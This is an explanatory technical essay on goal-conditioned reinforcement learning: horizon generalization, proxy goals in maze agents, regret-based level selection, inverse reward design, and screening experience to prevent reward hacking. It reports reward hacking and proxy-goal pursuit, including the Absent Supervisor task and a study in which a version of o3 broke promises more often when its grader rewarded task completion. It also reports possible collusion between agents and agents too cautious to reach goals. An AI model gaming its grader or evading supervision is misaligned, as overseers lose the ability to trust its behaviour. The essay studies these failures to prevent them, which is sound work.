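An agent that can reach every nearby place could in principle reach a distant one through a series of nearby steps. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) examines when an agent will do this without anyone specifying the places in between. The paper defines a policy as generalizing over the horizon if being optimal for all goals closer than some distance c makes it optimal for all goals.

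They connect this to a property they call planning invariance. Suppose a planner picks a waypoint w on the way from the agent's position s to the goal g. The policy is planning invariant if it acts the same towards both:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

The planner has to use a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), so that going from state s to goal g through a waypoint w is never shorter than the distance from s to g. The distance may differ by direction, since an agent can drop off a ledge that it cannot climb. Researchers call such a measure a quasimetric.

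Planning invariance can extend an agent's success on nearby goals to farther ones. Suppose an agent always makes the best move towards any goal up to 10 steps away, and its goal is now 20 steps away. The halfway point on the shortest path is 10 steps away, so the agent makes the best move towards it. If the agent is planning invariant, it makes the same move when given only the final goal, so it also acts correctly for goals up to 20 steps away. The same argument then covers goals 40 steps away, 80 steps away and so on. Without planning invariance, success on nearby goals doesn't guarantee success on farther ones. Myers and colleagues construct a policy that is perfect for every goal up to a given distance but makes a wrong move for a goal one step beyond it.

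The proof assumes that the agent handles every nearby goal from every starting place, so the proof covers unfamiliar combinations of start and goal but not unfamiliar rooms. Without this assumption, planning invariance is not enough. A policy that moves at random is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores its goal, but it is poor at reaching even nearby goals, so it has no short-range skill to extend to distant ones.

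Real agents also make errors at each doubling. To allow for this, the researchers assume that success falls by a constant factor η whenever the distance doubles. They define an agent's reach as its success rate added up over all distances, in units of the distance at which it always succeeds:

reach = 1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + …

With η = 0.1 the reach is 1.125, barely more than that of an agent that always fails beyond its training distance. When η is 0.5 or higher, the sum is infinite, and so is the reach, but the agent can still fail most of the time. After five doublings, an agent with η = 0.5 succeeds 3 percent of the time and one with η = 0.8 succeeds 33 percent.

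The constant factor may also overestimate success at longer distances. In the example with 95 percent success per leg, doubling the route from ten legs to twenty multiplies success by 0.60, and doubling it again to forty multiplies success by 0.36. The factor keeps falling with each doubling, and the total reach is only 19 legs.

### How far trained agents get

Myers and colleagues first tested their theory in a small maze, using 3,000 recordings of 50 random moves each. Only 14 percent of the possible start and goal pairs appeared together in any recording. One policy relied on the average travel times in the recordings. A second policy used the same times but first corrected them: whenever a route through a third place was shorter than the estimate between two places, the shorter value replaced it. The second policy kept nearly all of its success as goals got farther away. Giving it waypoints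 did not improve its results, as planning invariance predicts.

The researchers then trained neural networks on the same maze and compared success with and without waypoints. Networks that measured straight-line distance between their internal representations of places kept about half of their success when the distance to the goal doubled. A network built to obey the triangle inequality kept about 80 percent and gained the least from waypoints. Across the five trained networks, those that kept more of their success at the longer distance gained less from waypoints. The random policy was an exception, as expected. Five networks in one small maze are limited evidence, and the networks differed in their training objectives as well as their structure.

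In a larger test, a simulated four-legged robot trained on goals up to 10 metres away and then tried to reach more distant ones. Every method succeeded less often on the distant goals, but some declined much less than others. The network that obeyed the triangle inequality also did better than a standard one in an S-shaped maze and with a simulated humanoid, in tests with goals up to 50 metres away.

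Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, combined such a network with updates that span many steps. Their method outperformed earlier ones on simulated tasks of up to 4,000 steps. The tests included a maze 50 percent larger than any other in OGBench, a widely used set of goal-reaching tasks, and its routes were up to 1,000 percent longer than those in the training recordings.

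In *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on OGBench recordings that each covered at most four cells of a maze. To measure success at every distance, they placed intermediate test goals along the shortest path to each of the benchmark's distant goals. All methods performed worse once goals lay more than four cells away. In the largest maze, called giant, every method scored zero on the farthest goals, which required an agent to combine about eight recordings.

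The researchers' own method, BYOL-γ, declined most slowly. In addition to imitation, it trains the network to predict its own representation of later states from the current one. This encourages the network to represent places similarly if one leads to the other, so an unfamiliar distant goal looks more like a familiar nearby one.

These results do not show why the agents failed. When the goal is farther away, the pairing of start and goal is less familiar, but the agent also has to take more steps, which gives it more chances to fall over or take a wrong turn.

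### When distant training goals make an agent worse

Agents may fail on distant goals because they trained only on near ones. But Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, found that adding distant goals to training can make an agent worse at reaching even nearby goals.

An ordinary test could not have revealed this, because agents trained on distant goals are usually also tested on them. The researchers therefore separated the distances to the training goals, to the final test goal, and to the goal the agent received at any moment. A planner with perfect knowledge of the task supplied a series of subgoals, each a fixed number of steps ahead. The researchers kept the task and the subgoals the same and changed only the training goals.

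Agents that learned by imitation got much worse as their training goals got farther away. Reinforcement learning agents declined less, by an amount that depended on the method. The main comparison averages results from four tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, so it is not direct evidence about mazes. However, the proposed explanation applies to any task in which different routes lead to the same place.

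Suppose, for example, that a corridor forks into two branches that meet again after ten squares, and the recorded runs take each branch half the time. A training goal five squares ahead lies in one branch, so it shows which way the recorded agent turned, which is one bit of information. A goal fifteen squares ahead lies past the point where the branches meet, so it shows nothing about the turn. If four in five training goals are that far away, the goal provides only 0.2 bits on average. Mistakes have a similar effect. When a recorded agent takes a wrong turn, corrects it and later reaches some place, relabelling turns the whole detour into an example of how to get there.

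Zhou and colleagues prove that, in a given set of recordings, a later state can never say more about the current action than an earlier one. They also prove a limit on how much a trained policy can depend on its goal:

E[D(π, β)²] ≤ E[Δ²] / (8α²) + I(A; G | S)

π is the policy that training aims for, and β is the average behaviour in the recordings when the goal is ignored. D measures how differently the two choose actions. The last term is the information that the goal G adds about the action A once the state S is known. Δ is the difference in estimated value between the best and worst actions, and a smaller α makes training follow those values more and the recorded actions less. If both terms on the right are small, the agent behaves almost the same as one that ignores its goal.

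An agent that learns by imitation has no value estimates, so only the information term applies to it. This helps explain why reinforcement learning agents did better. But value estimates also help less as goals get farther away, because discounting shrinks the differences in value.

The theorem alone does not explain why agents became worse at nearby goals, because a perfect learner in the fork example would ignore the goal when it lies past the meeting point but still use it when it lies in one of the branches. The researchers therefore tested real networks, measuring how much a small change to the goal altered an agent's action, compared with a small change to the agent's own state. In agents that had trained on more distant goals, changing the goal had less relative effect at every distance, including short ones. Mixing unrelated goals into the training data also reduced this effect. The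 researchers caution that this measure is local and does not estimate the information itself.

To restore the lost sensitivity, the researchers trained a teacher only on nearby subgoals, then trained the main agent to match both the teacher's actions and the way those actions responded to changes in the state. Compared with the same method without the second requirement, success in OGBench's giant maze rose from 68 to 73 percent for a rolling ball, from 73 to 87 percent for a four-legged robot and from 35 to 39 percent for a humanoid. A difference in network design may account for part of these gains. Success rose more in a task with three cubes, from 4 to 30 percent.

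The agents in these maze tests learned from OGBench's standard navigation recordings instead of the short fragments that Lawson and colleagues used, which probably explains why they had some success in the giant maze. Agents trained by plain imitation still reached at most 1 percent of the goals there.

Agents could keep performing well when a few of their training goals were far away, as long as most were close. The best mixture depended on the training method.

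### Finding out why an agent failed

A designer whose agent misses distant goals can narrow down the cause by measuring the agent's success at each distance, its success with waypoints, and where its failed runs end.

Suppose an agent reaches 95 percent of goals 10 steps away, the farthest it trained on, but only 20 percent of goals 100 steps away. The designer then gives it a waypoint every 10 steps. Even if the agent handles each of the ten legs as well as it did in training, it should complete only about 60 percent of the routes (0.95^10). If success rises from 20 to 60 percent, the agent could already handle each leg but could not link them without help. If it had already reached 60 percent of the distant goals without waypoints, adding them would probably change little, because the failures would come from the same occasional errors it makes on short routes.

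If success stays at 20 percent with waypoints, the agent may be failing at particular places on the route, or its actions may depend too little on its goal, as with the agents that Zhou and colleagues trained on distant goals. Testing it on nearby goals from many starting places would help to distinguish these two explanations. An agent with a proxy goal may also ignore waypoints. In that case, where it ends up is more informative, since the mouse that learned to go to the corner, for example, would keep ending up there.

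| Likely cause | Success as distance grows | Effect of waypoints | Where failed runs end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips on each leg | Falls steadily | Little | Scattered along the route |
| Too little reach | Drops beyond the training distance | Large | In varied places |
| Inattention to the goal | Often poor even nearby | Little | In similar places for different goals |
| Proxy goal | Depends on where the proxy leads | Varies | Together at one wrong place |

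When an agent's runs end close together, it may have learned a proxy goal, but it may also be stuck in a dead end or following the most common route in its recordings. The designer can start it somewhere else and see whether it gets back to the same place past unfamiliar obstacles. If it does, that is better evidence that it is heading there, in the sense of Langosco and colleagues' comparison between agents and devices.

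The waypoint test also works best with a planner that knows the whole map. When an agent has to choose its own subgoals, it may fail because it chose badly. Lawson and colleagues compared agents with and without a second network that learned to propose subgoals, using the recordings of at most four cells. These are the percentages of goals the agents reached:

| Maze | Imitation | Imitation with subgoals | BYOL-γ | BYOL-γ with subgoals |
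|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 45 | 60 | 61 | 76 |
| Four-legged robot, large | 3 | 11 | 21 | 29 |
| Humanoid, medium | 29 | 35 | 54 | 61 |
| Humanoid, large | 6 | 4 | 14 | 21 |

Subgoals helped in seven of the eight comparisons, which suggests that some of the failures occurred because the goals were too far away. Even with subgoals, the agents failed to reach most goals in the large mazes, and the table cannot show whether poor subgoals or poor walking caused this. HIQL, an older method that combines subgoals with reinforcement learning, reached 67 percent of the goals with the four-legged robot in the large maze but only 28 percent with the humanoid. *MSPR* (2026) also found HIQL the strongest method in all five environments it tested with short recordings.

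An agent could also have both too little reach and a proxy goal. If nearby training goals rarely lie behind walls, walking straight towards the goal earns almost the same reward as following the shortest path. The agent might learn to head straight for the goal and then fail on distant goals, which more often require a detour. No study has shown that training on near goals teaches agents this proxy. Myers and colleagues and Lawson and colleagues report how often their agents succeeded at different distances, but not where the failed runs ended.

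Waypoints alone would not show which problem an agent has, because the straight line between two close waypoints is usually open, so they would help with either. A better test would use two goals at the same walking distance, one at the end of a straight corridor and one behind a wall. An agent limited by distance should do about equally badly on both. An agent that follows a straight-line heading should reach the goal in the corridor but get stuck against the wall in the other case. The designer could then start the stuck agent partway round the wall, only a few steps from the goal. If it turns back towards the wall, distance cannot be the reason.

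## What changes to training keep an agent on the intended goal?

Changing the levels an agent trains on helps when the reward is right but the agent might learn a proxy goal. When the reward itself may be wrong, it helps to make the agent rely on it less. A remedy for one problem can make the other worse. Early stopping, for example, limits the harm from a wrong reward but can leave a proxy goal in place.

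### Judging a policy by its worst level

In the earlier cheese example, the mouse that always went to the corner lost 0.7 in 1 percent of mazes, which barely affected its average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging a policy by the level where it falls furthest short:

worst-case regret of π = the largest value, over all levels θ, of V*(θ) − V(π, θ)

The regret of policy π in level θ is V*(θ) − V(π, θ), the best return possible in that level minus the return the policy gets. The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 0.7, and the one that always finds the cheese by a slightly longer route has a regret of 0.01. Minimax regret training looks for the policy with the lowest worst-case regret across levels.

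Their second theorem states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return after deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever mixture of levels it meets. An agent that sees the whole level could in principle use the best policy for each one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that loses at most ε in any level, and therefore at most ε on average over any mixture. This guarantee doesn't require the designer to know what the proxy goal might be. Under their first theorem, by contrast, a policy with a good average return can still pursue the proxy goal everywhere.

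The guarantee covers only levels that the training program can produce. It weakens if the search for the worst level is imperfect or if the agent cannot see everything that matters. Suppose the cheese is behind one of two identical doors and the agent has time to try only one. Choosing at random loses half the reward on average, and no policy has a better worst case. The objective then does not reward the agent for reducing its regret below one half in any other maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that first minimizes regret on the worst levels and then keeps reducing it on the rest.

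Regret is a better criterion than low return because a search for low returns would pick unsolvable levels. If walls enclose the cheese, every policy gets a return of 0, but regret is also 0 because no policy could do better. When the researchers selected levels by low return, about 80 percent of the selected levels were unsolvable in most of their cheese-in-the-corner settings, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary levels. Agents trained on the selected levels performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

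### Finding the levels that matter

The researchers tested the idea with a mouse in three kinds of maze, each 13 squares to a side with walls placed at random:

| Maze | Rewarded goal | Ordinary levels | Mostly distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
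| Keys and chests | Open chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

In the second maze, touching either object ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets no reward. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and further runs used either no distinguishing levels or only distinguishing levels.

The ordinary method, domain randomisation, draws new levels from a fixed mixture. The researchers compared it with two methods in which a program called an adversary selects levels with high regret. Prioritised level replay (PLR) stores up to 4,096 levels. It alternates between sampling new levels, of which it keeps those with the highest estimated regret, and training the agent on stored levels. If the mouse goes to the corner, mazes with cheese elsewhere rank highest in estimated regret, so the mouse trains in them more often.

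PLR can replay a useful level only after sampling it. If 1 percent of levels are distinguishing, the program has to sample about 410,000 levels to find 4,096 of them. If one in 100,000 is, it has to sample about 410 million. The other method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels it has already used. In the main experiments, it could add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting place, but it could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. It could still produce many similar mazes from a single maze with cheese in an unusual place.

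Both methods need an estimate of regret. One version of the experiment calculated the best possible return exactly, for example by finding the shortest path to the cheese. The other used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level, minus its recent average. A designer can use the second in games too complicated to solve, but it is accurate only if the agent has done well at some point.

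### How many unusual levels are enough?

Domain randomisation needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10 percent of training levels to prevent the failure in the corner and keys mazes, and about 1 percent in the dish maze. In CoinRun, 2 percent had been enough to prevent most failures. All the regret-based methods were robust at 1 percent in the corner maze, and some were robust at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was highly robust in all three mazes at every nonzero share the researchers tested, including one in 100,000.

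These thresholds depend on the details of the maze. In the dish maze, the researchers gave the mouse the cheese's position in one channel and the dish's position in six, to make the dish easier to follow. With one channel for each, even domain randomisation was fairly robust at small shares. With more channels for the dish, it failed more often, while the results of the regret-based methods changed little. A designer therefore cannot assume that 1 or 10 percent is a safe share for another game, where the proxy may be easier or harder to detect.

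Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured proxy return, to check that the agents had learned the wrong goal rather than lost their skills. After training, they gave the mouse a point in distinguishing levels for reaching the corner for the first time, or for reaching the dish. Agents with low true return in these levels had high proxy return, and they still did well in ordinary levels. In the keys maze, the researchers measured the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. This is weaker evidence, because a mouse that had trouble finding chests would also accumulate keys.

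They also mapped success by cheese position, keeping the walls and starting place fixed while putting the cheese in each of 122 squares in turn. They coloured each square by the agent's average return. The area of success generally grew with a larger share of distinguishing levels or a more advanced method. Some agents still had blind spots, squares where they did not reliably collect the cheese, which an average over random mazes would largely hide. The maps cover one layout and one agent per setting, so they cannot establish which squares are usually difficult.

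The regret-based methods took about twice as long to train, for example 80 minutes instead of 40 in the corner maze, because they played extra episodes to evaluate levels. Domain randomisation did not catch up when it was trained for longer. In the dish maze, it was still less robust after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods were after 200 million.

When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, no method could select them, and ACCEL succeeded only in a version that could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. In effect, the designer of that version supplied the missing variety by allowing those edits. This is much easier than listing every proxy goal, but the designer still has to think of which features to vary.

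### When the regret estimate is wrong

In the keys maze, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation when it estimated regret from the agent's own best results. Suppose a mouse could open three chests in a level with many keys but has never opened more than one. Its estimated regret there is 0, although its true regret is about 2. In an ordinary level, it once opened three chests and now averages two, so its estimated regret is 1. The adversary therefore picks the ordinary level, even though the mouse has less to learn there about the intended goal.

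Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse seldom achieves a high return there by luck, and the estimate stays too low. ACCEL then made the problem worse by copying levels that the estimate had wrongly favoured. With the exact calculation, ACCEL did well in the same maze, which suggests that the estimate caused the problem.

An alternative is to use a second agent to estimate what return is achievable in a level. PAIRED, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains a protagonist, an antagonist and a level designer. It estimates regret as the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's. Training rewards the designer and the antagonist for increasing this gap and the protagonist for reducing it. Impossible levels should therefore bring the designer little reward, because neither agent can score in them.

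Dharna and colleagues describe how this failed in a robotics task where the designing program set the resistance of a joint while each agent was moving. The program appeared to distinguish between the agents, applying stronger forces to the protagonist and making the task easier for the antagonist. If the antagonist earned 0.9 under light resistance and the protagonist 0.1 under heavy resistance, the estimated regret would be 0.8. But if no agent could earn more than 0.1 under the heavy resistance, the protagonist would have nothing to learn from the comparison.

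Dennis and colleagues did not establish exactly how the program told the agents apart. It may have used differences in the states they had begun to visit. The antagonist might also have learned to return to states that identified it, in which case "collusion" would be a fair description. The program can give the agents different tasks only if it can change the task during an episode. It cannot do this when both agents enter the same maze and the walls stay fixed.

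### When the reward is wrong in rare levels

All of this assumes that the reward reliably distinguishes levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues state. Suppose a bug makes the automatic check reward reaching the corner instead of the cheese in one maze out of 10,000. In ordinary training, following the bug would raise the average return by at most 0.0001. But a mouse that goes to the cheese would have high measured regret in those mazes, so a regret-based adversary could select them repeatedly, just as it can select rare mazes that teach the right goal.

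Varied levels may also fail to remove one proxy goal, pursuing whatever the grader will accept. The grader is the process that scores the agent, and a policy with this goal can earn full reward in every level. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) raise this objection for language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what its grader rewarded. A late version of OpenAI's o3, from a run without safety training, broke a promise in 87 percent of trials when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, and in 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The larger gap in the late version is evidence that reward-seeking grew during that run, but not that variety caused it. *Physics of RL*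 offers a mathematical toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make such traits more common. None of this is direct evidence about mazes, and an agent with no internal representation of its grader would not count as reward-seeking under Højmark and colleagues' definition.

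### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the possibility that a reward is wrong in situations its designer never considered. Their agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer was thinking of. The chance that a designer with intended reward w writes the reward w′ for training map M is

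P(w′ | w, M) ∝ exp(κ × the return, measured by w, of the behaviour that w′ produces in M)

κ is how reliably the designer picks a reward that works. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward.

Suppose a robot has to cross grass and dirt to reach a target, with a penalty of 1 for each step. The training map has no lava, and the written reward includes no penalty for it. The robot starts with a probability of one half that lava is harmless and one half that each square of it should carry a penalty of 10. For simplicity, suppose the designer could choose only between the two corresponding rewards. Both produce the same route on the training map, so the designer had no reason to prefer either. The missing penalty therefore gives no information about whether lava is harmful, and the probabilities stay at one half.

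The same omission would let the robot be almost certain that lava was safe if the training map had contained a shortcut across two squares of lava that saved four steps. Without a penalty, the robot would take the shortcut, which would gain 4 if lava is harmless and lose 16 if it is not. With κ = 1, a designer who considered lava harmless would leave out the penalty 98 percent of the time, while one who wanted the robot to avoid lava would leave it out about once in nine million times.

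The robot trained without lava now enters a new map, where the direct route takes ten steps and crosses two squares of lava, and a detour takes fourteen steps. Under the written reward, the direct route is better. Under the two possible intended rewards, the direct route's total penalty is 10 if lava is harmless and 30 if it is harmful, while the detour's is 14 in both cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the agent plan for the worst of the plausible rewards, so it takes the detour. A robot that minimised the average penalty would also take the detour if the chance that lava is harmful was above 20 percent. In the researchers' grid-world experiments, agents that planned cautiously crossed lava much less often than agents that followed the written reward.

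Such caution can keep a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose the target is worth 20 and the only route is the ten-step one across the lava. The trip returns 10 if lava is harmless and −10 if it is not, so a robot that plans for the worst case stays where it is. This is more likely with distant goals, because a longer route is more likely to cross unfamiliar ground. The caution also depends on the robot being able to distinguish lava from familiar terrain. If its sensors register only reddish dirt, it won't be uncertain about the reward there.

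Inverse reward design can also make an agent doubt a correct reward. In the original CoinRun training, an agent using this method would remain unsure whether the designer intended it to reach the coin or the end of the level, even though the written reward was correctly tied to the coin. Unlike an ordinary agent, it might recognise the ambiguity, but it would need more information to resolve it.

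### Rejecting experience that would teach an exploit

Inverse reward design needs a set of possible rewards and a way to plan with them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) instead presents a method that screens what a trial-and-error agent learns from. The method first uses recordings that contain no exploits to train a reward model, which predicts the reward for each action, and Q-values, which estimate the return that follows. It then screens each new step of experience.

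1. If the observed reward is close to the predicted one, the program adds the step to the agent's training data.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of updates. Only one copy learns from the new step.
3. It runs both copies from the same starting states and scores them with the agent's current reward model and Q-values.
4. If the copy that learned from the new step scores lower, the program discards the step and resets the environment. Otherwise it keeps the step.

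One of the test tasks, Absent Supervisor, is a small navigation problem in which the shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment square. In the initial recordings, a supervisor is always present and crossing the square carries a penalty. In the full task, the supervisor is absent half the time, and crossing the square then carries no penalty. The designer wants the agent to avoid the square in either case.

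The first time the agent crosses without a supervisor, it receives more reward than the model predicted. The copy trained on this step starts to cross more often. The reward model still predicts a penalty, so that copy scores lower and the program discards the step. Training the copies for thousands of updates is essential. When the researchers compared the agent before and after a single update, the method did not reliably prevent exploits, because the agent's behaviour changed only after its Q-values had begun to favour the exploit.

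The researchers tested the screening method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. Ordinary agents learned the exploits, but agents with the screening method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. In one grid world, standing in a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, so the researchers had to score the copies with a simulation that the illusion did not affect.

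A simpler method achieved much of the same success. Opryshko and colleagues also froze the reward model after the initial recordings and trained agents on its predictions, without rejecting any steps. These agents matched those trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. They failed badly in Absent Supervisor, where the screened agents did well. They also did worse in the tomato world, but that comparison was unfair because they lacked the illusion-free simulation. The clearest evidence that screening helps therefore comes from one task, while the clean recordings seem to matter in all of them. In the one grid world where the researchers left out the initial training, screened agents did no better than ordinary ones.

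Opryshko and colleagues prove a guarantee that depends on the accuracy of the scores. If each score is within ε of the copy's true return, the program rejects any step that would lower true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε. When the program simulates the environment exactly and averages over enough runs, the error is at most

ε ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × ε_R + γⁿ × ε_Q

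Here n is the number of steps in each scoring run, and ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors in the reward model and the Q-values. With the grid-world settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, an error of 0.01 in every predicted reward can add up to a total error of 0.16. Over 200 steps with γ = 0.99, the total can reach 0.87. The guarantee can therefore become much weaker for distant goals, although the researchers expect many errors to cancel because the program scores both copies in the same way.

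Shortening the scoring runs can reward the wrong behavior. In early tests, an agent that behaved as intended sometimes had to cross several low-reward states to reach a better region, while an exploiting agent stayed where it was. When the runs ended before the first agent reached that region, the exploiting agent scored higher. Longer runs corrected this, but they take more computation.

Training the simulated robots took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual, depending largely on how often a surprising reward triggered a comparison. The slowdown was greatest for a running robot called HalfCheetah, which was also the one task where screened agents scored slightly below those trained on the true reward. The researchers suspect that the program sometimes rejected harmless steps, or that the resets interrupted learning. The difference in scores was within the range of random variation, so the rejection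 of harmless steps is a plausible but unproven explanation.

The program can also accept steps it should reject. Removing two walls from Absent Supervisor after the initial training opened a new route around the punishment square. Agents could learn to use it, but the program became less reliable at rejecting the exploit. Increasing the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten had a similar effect, though it changed only the image. Changes like these are common in games that generate a new layout for every episode.

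The researchers see one advantage of the method over penalties that keep an agent close to a known policy, such as the one Laidlaw and colleagues proposed for correlated proxies. In the grid worlds, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank an agent trained on the true reward above both the starting policy and an exploiting agent. In Rocks and Diamonds, no strength did so in any of the ten runs. In Absent Supervisor, a suitable strength existed in 40 to 100 percent of runs, depending on how they set up the comparison. They ranked finished policies and did not train new agents with the penalty, so this is evidence about which policies the penalty favours, not about how agents trained with it would behave.

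Screening would not have stopped the boat in CoastRunners from circling. If the reward model has learned to reward hitting targets, the copy that circles scores higher, so the program keeps the experience. Opryshko and colleagues therefore describe their method as a complement to better rewards, including potential-based shaping.

This method might even preserve a proxy goal when the reward is correct. Suppose the initial recordings contain only mazes with cheese in the corner, and the reward model has learned to predict reward for the corner. If the mouse later finds cheese elsewhere, the unexpected reward triggers a comparison. The copy that learns from this experience goes to the corner less often, so the reward model may give it a lower score. The program would then discard the experience that could correct the mouse's goal. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting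 model can entrench bad preferences, but none of their seven main tasks tests this case. Initial recordings with cheese in many places would reduce the risk, if someone had checked the reward in those mazes.
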